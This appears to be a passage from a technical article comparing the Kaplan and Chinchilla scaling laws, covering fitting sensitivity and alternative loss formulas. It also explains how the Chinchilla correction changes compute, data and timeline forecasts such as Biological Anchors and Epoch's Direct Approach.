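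On Porian et al.'s runs, leaving the embedding out of the model size changed the law substantially, and more so at large budgets, while leaving it out of the compute had little effect. Porian et al.'s own experiments could not separate the two effects because they calculated compute from model size, which changed both at once. The results are not directly comparable, though. The formula relates loss to size and data, so compute matters only afterwards, in finding the best size for a given budget. Porian et al. compared models at equal compute, so a miscount would change which models they compared.

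The choice of runs can also determine the fitted optimum. At budgets above 10²² FLOPs, Li and colleagues got an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only runs with 18 or fewer, and above 22 when they used only runs with 22 or more. The starting values given to the fitting program mattered too. On the Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants returned almost the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. Fits to Porian's runs were less sensitive, and four of the five ways of choosing starting values gave a ratio close to Chinchilla's. On Li's own models, the widest search gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's.

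Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain part of this fragility in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Many developers train all their small models at one ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter. Data then grows in proportion to model size, and if α and β are nearly equal, the loss penalties for limited size and limited data shrink together. Fitting the runs gives the total penalty but not how much each one contributes, which determines the optimal model size. The researchers proved that this problem gets worse as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

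They then trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters in two arrangements. The first used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the second combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. Laws fitted to the second arrangement had the lower error on new runs in 97.3 percent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the first arrangement gave a size exponent of 0.36 and the second gave 0.68. Neither number is good evidence about the true exponent, since the second fit put the unavoidable loss E at zero, which is impossible for real text. The second arrangement's advantage is less certain for larger models. In ten public collections of training runs, similarly broad coverage of model sizes and data amounts gave better results in only about half the comparisons.

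This work raises a concern about method but does not overturn the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann's runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, which easily passes the test for sufficient spread that Kricheli and colleagues propose. The problem does not affect Porian's main result, because an IsoFLOP curve varies this ratio at each compute budget, and its lowest point can be found without separating the penalties.

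### A different formula

A more basic objection is that Hoffmann's formula may have the wrong shape. It adds the size penalty to the data penalty, so the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large grids of runs, one public and one their own. They found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest, and proposed

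L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the new formula is the same as Hoffmann's. Kaplan's group had used a similar outer exponent in 2020. On the two grids, k was about 0.41 and 0.31, and the new formula predicted held-out runs much better than Hoffmann's, especially for models trained on unusually large or small amounts of data for their size. On the public grid, the average error for larger models fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. On the original Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

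Videau and colleagues argue that Porian's group, like Pearce and Song, corrected the fitting but kept a flawed formula for the loss. This is a fair criticism of Pearce and Song's derivation, which uses the formula well outside the range of the data it was fitted to. It applies less to Porian's exponents, which come from IsoFLOP curves and do not assume any formula for the loss.

The outer exponent k does not itself move the optimum, because raising the sum to a positive power leaves its minimum in the same place. The size exponent is still β/(α+β), but α and β take different values when k is also fitted. The resulting size exponent was about 0.55 on the public grid and 0.46 on Meta's own grid. The Chinchilla value lies between these two, and both are far from Kaplan's 0.73.

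Small differences like these still matter for very large models. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 34 times Chinchilla's, Hoffmann's formula fitted to the public grid gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter. The new formula gives between 20 and 40, as do two estimates Videau's group made directly from the slope of the measured losses. On Meta's own grid, the optimal ratio rises with compute instead of falling. Videau and colleagues think differences in data and in how each group set the batch size and learning rate may explain part of this, so a ratio measured with one training recipe may not hold for another.

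## What the correction does to compute forecasts

Forecasters have used scaling laws to estimate how much computation, text and time it would take to build much more capable AI systems. Replacing the Kaplan law with the Chinchilla law raises some of these estimates and lowers others, depending on whether the forecast starts from a compute budget, a model size or a level of performance.

### Fixed compute, fixed size and fixed loss

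The table gives one example of each, using the adjusted Kaplan law with its exponent of 0.73. For fixed compute and fixed size, the Chinchilla column assumes 20 tokens per parameter. For fixed loss, it uses Hoffmann's loss formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real model.

| Held fixed | Result | Adjusted Kaplan law | Chinchilla law |
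|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | Parameters | 112 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | Training tokens | 0.74 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Size of 10¹⁴ parameters | Compute in FLOPs | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Loss of 1.92 nats | Compute in FLOPs | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |

At a fixed compute budget, following the Chinchilla law takes 55 times as much text as following the Kaplan law, which makes a data shortage much more likely. A Kaplan run would require little more than the 600 billion tokens in RefinedWeb, while a Chinchilla run would require nearly 70 datasets of that size. A rough 2022 count put the text publicly available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens, excluding private messages and transcripts of audio and video. By that count, the available text was four times what the Kaplan run would require, but less than a tenth of what the Chinchilla run would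 require.

A lower loss is still possible when text is scarce, but it takes much more compute. In the last row, the run with Kaplan's split uses 0.74 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla run that matches its loss has about 260 billion parameters and uses 4.4 trillion tokens. To reach the same loss, Kaplan's split therefore needs a sixth of the text but about 70 times the compute.

The correction raises the compute forecast for a model of a given size. The Kaplan law pairs a model of 10¹⁴ parameters with 0.7 trillion training tokens, and the Chinchilla law pairs it with 2,000 trillion, which takes 2,800 times as much compute.

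All the Kaplan figures come from far outside the range in which Kaplan and colleagues trusted their own law. Under that law, the amount of text needed for compute-optimal training grows only as about C^0.26. Their separate law for limited data has the loss falling as D^−0.095, so with that much text the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03. Their compute law has it falling faster, as C^−0.05. The two curves cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. Kaplan's group expected its laws to fail at or before that point, and speculated that 1.7 nats might be close to the true unpredictability of text. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs is almost 600 times the compute at the crossing.

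### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast to start from a model size is that of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford that much. The report combines six hypotheses about the requirement, and Cotra gave the most weight to a family based on neural networks:

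training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, meaning the time in which it does what a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. H is the length of an example in subjective seconds. It is short for predicting the next word but could be years for learning to run a long project. Cotra took F from estimates of the brain's computation, centered on 10¹⁶ FLOPs. From F and the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra estimated P at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOPs, depending on H.

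Cotra's exponent α was about 0.8. Under the adjusted Kaplan law, compute-optimal tokens grow as C^0.27 and parameters as C^0.73, so tokens grow as N^0.37. Cotra's value is much closer to the exponent in Kaplan's rule for avoiding overfitting, under which data should grow as N^0.74. Biological Anchors therefore already assumed far more data for very large models than the compute-optimal Kaplan law would have, and the Chinchilla result changed it by less than the factor of 2,800 above.

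Correcting the scaling law still changed the compute forecast a good deal. In 2022 a reader reran the neural network estimate with the exponent α centered on 1 instead of 0.8, and raised the data for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion examples to 21.2 trillion, the figure in Hoffmann's paper. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300 times. Most of the increase came from the new data figure for a trillion parameters, which alone multiplies the data by 134. The higher exponent adds only a factor of three between 10¹² and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

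People disagreed about whether this should lengthen timelines. In comments on the LessWrong link post for Hoffmann's paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton considered a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones. If data grew in proportion to model size, the model would need 10 times more compute than Cotra's exponent implied. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the neural network hypotheses. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the news should shorten timelines overall, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute.

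Hilton was right about the arithmetic of Cotra's model, and Kokotajlo was right about how the discovery affected developers. Training did not become more expensive in 2022, since anyone could still use the old recipe and get the same result. The case for longer timelines holds only if a transformative model must be about as large as a brain and trained in the compute-optimal way. That assumption is weak because a person has limited experience to learn from, so evolution may have favored a large brain that learns from little data. A smaller network trained on far more data might do as well.

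Later events suggest that the dispute concerned one of the smaller errors in the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses why Cotra's median date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the forecast, and most of Crox's criticisms also apply to the original. Both forecasts assumed that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but the actual factor was 10.7. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 percent a year when it was actually about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it.

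A rough calculation shows the relative size of the two errors. A requirement 300 times higher takes about four and a half more years to meet if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and less than two and a half if it grows by a factor of 10.7. When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved further, from 2043 to 2030.

### The change of law as algorithmic progress

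Switching to a better split of the compute budget is a kind of algorithmic progress, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much it contributed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with older and newer methods, measured how much compute each method saved, and extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. They estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers that followed the Kaplan law accounts for a factor of 352, and switching to the Chinchilla law accounts for another factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the switch makes up about 16 percent of the total.

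Gundlach and colleagues derived the figure of 3.7 from Hoffmann's loss formula, not from training runs. They assumed the formula is correct, worked out the loss that Kaplan's split would give, and calculated how much less compute the optimal split would need to match it. The figure grows with the budget, reaching about 270 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. But they used Hoffmann's original constants, and with the corrected ones the same calculation gives 2.4 at the 2023 budget and about 70 at the larger one.

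It also assumes that developers had been following the Kaplan law. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe behind many models is unknown, and GPT-3 clearly didn't follow the law, since it was smaller than the law advised. By the corrected formula, if OpenAI had split GPT-3's budget as the law advised, it would have used 5.5 times as much compute as the resulting loss required. Its actual split used only about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3's loss required.

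The total is even less certain, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and changing the measured difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The broader conclusion that some improvements save more at larger budgets is better supported for the change of scaling law, because the gap between two rules with different exponents must widen as the budget grows. A forecaster who adds algorithmic progress at a fixed rate per year, independent of compute, would miss this effect.

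### Forecasting the loss

The two laws also disagreed about how quickly the loss falls with compute. Kaplan's group fitted its unadjusted results with L ∝ C^−0.057, which has no floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Its adjusted law has an exponent of 0.050 and gives about 1.2 nats at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, well below the irreducible loss of 1.82 nats in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The datasets and tokenizers differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but a curve with no floor must eventually fall below the true loss.

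In the Chinchilla formula, only the excess of the loss L over its floor E follows a power law in compute, L − E ∝ C^−γ. Pearce and Song calculated γ as 0.155 from Hoffmann's constants and 0.178 from the corrected ones. Both values are about three times Kaplan's exponent of 0.057, largely because γ describes the excess loss and Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is γ × (L − E)/L, which is only 0.07 when L is 3 nats, E is 1.82 and γ is 0.178. When Pearce and Song simulated a study of Kaplan's small models, left out the embedding and fitted a curve with no floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, reasonably close to Kaplan's.

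Porian and colleagues tested a loss forecast. They fitted a power law with a floor to their tuned runs, then trained a model with 901 million parameters on about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, three times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 2.943 nats, in line with the prediction, but this was a single run and a short extrapolation. The same kind of curve extrapolated poorly for untuned setups, and Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable loss trend indicates well-chosen settings.

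Their runs also show how a flawed study can produce a plausible loss curve. The long warmup and oversized batches raised the loss of small models, and leaving the head out of the compute count made those models appear to use less compute than they did. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from the Kaplan reproduction almost coincides with that of the corrected setup. A good match on loss would not have revealed that the size exponent was wrong.

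Studies that agree on the size exponent still disagree on the loss exponent. Porian and colleagues found a loss exponent of about 0.1, and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for their transformers. With an exponent of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute halves the excess loss, while under the Chinchilla values it falls to about a third.

This matters most for forecasts that start from the loss rather than the size of the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* (2023) treats the excess loss, L − E, as a measure of how easily one could tell a model's output from human writing. On average, each token gives an ideal judge L − E nats of evidence, so at an excess of 0.01 nats the judge needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. Epoch AI argues that a model whose writing could pass for human over the length of a scientific paper should be able to do the work of writing one. The scaling law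 gives the compute needed to reach the required excess loss. This is an upper bound on the compute needed for the work, because a model might do it without imitating people so closely. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the bound with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone will train such a system.

Epoch published the method a year before its own researchers corrected Hoffmann's constants, so the original estimates predate the correction. The correction changes the compute estimate substantially when the target loss is close to the floor. Reaching a loss 0.01 nats above the floor takes about 6 × 10³² FLOPs with Hoffmann's published constants and about 3 × 10³⁰ with the corrected ones. The floor is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite values from 1.68 to 2.01 nats from Porian's experiments alone. Part of that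 range reflects differences between datasets, but an error of even 0.1 nats in the floor would be ten times the 0.01 nats in this example.

### Long extrapolations and small models

Even a well-measured size exponent gives an uncertain prediction of model size at very large budgets. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs is about 20 million times the largest one to which Porian et al. fitted their law. Over that range, an error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the predicted model size by a factor of 1.4, and an error of 0.08 changes it by a factor of nearly 4. With compute fixed, the predicted amount of training text changes by the same factor in the opposite direction.

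Published exponents differ by about these amounts. Porian et al. measured 0.497 and 0.518 on their two datasets, and DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed its higher exponent to the dataset's high quality. Porian et al. suspect instead that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute used. If they are right, a shortage of new text would shift the optimum toward larger models, and an exponent measured with plentiful data would not apply to a developer who is running out of text.

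Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. Porian and colleagues say it is increasingly common to train medium-sized models on more data than is optimal for their size, and cite Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B. The usual reason is that a smaller model costs proportionally less to run after training.

Under the corrected loss formula, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. This takes 26 percent more training compute and five times as many tokens per parameter. Because the smaller model takes less compute to run, it makes up the difference once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens in use as the optimal model would have needed for training. Shrinking the model further quickly raises the training compute, which reaches about 4.5 times the optimal model's at a quarter of the size. A forecast that assumes 20 tokens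 per parameter will therefore tend to overestimate the size of heavily used models and underestimate how much text they are trained on.
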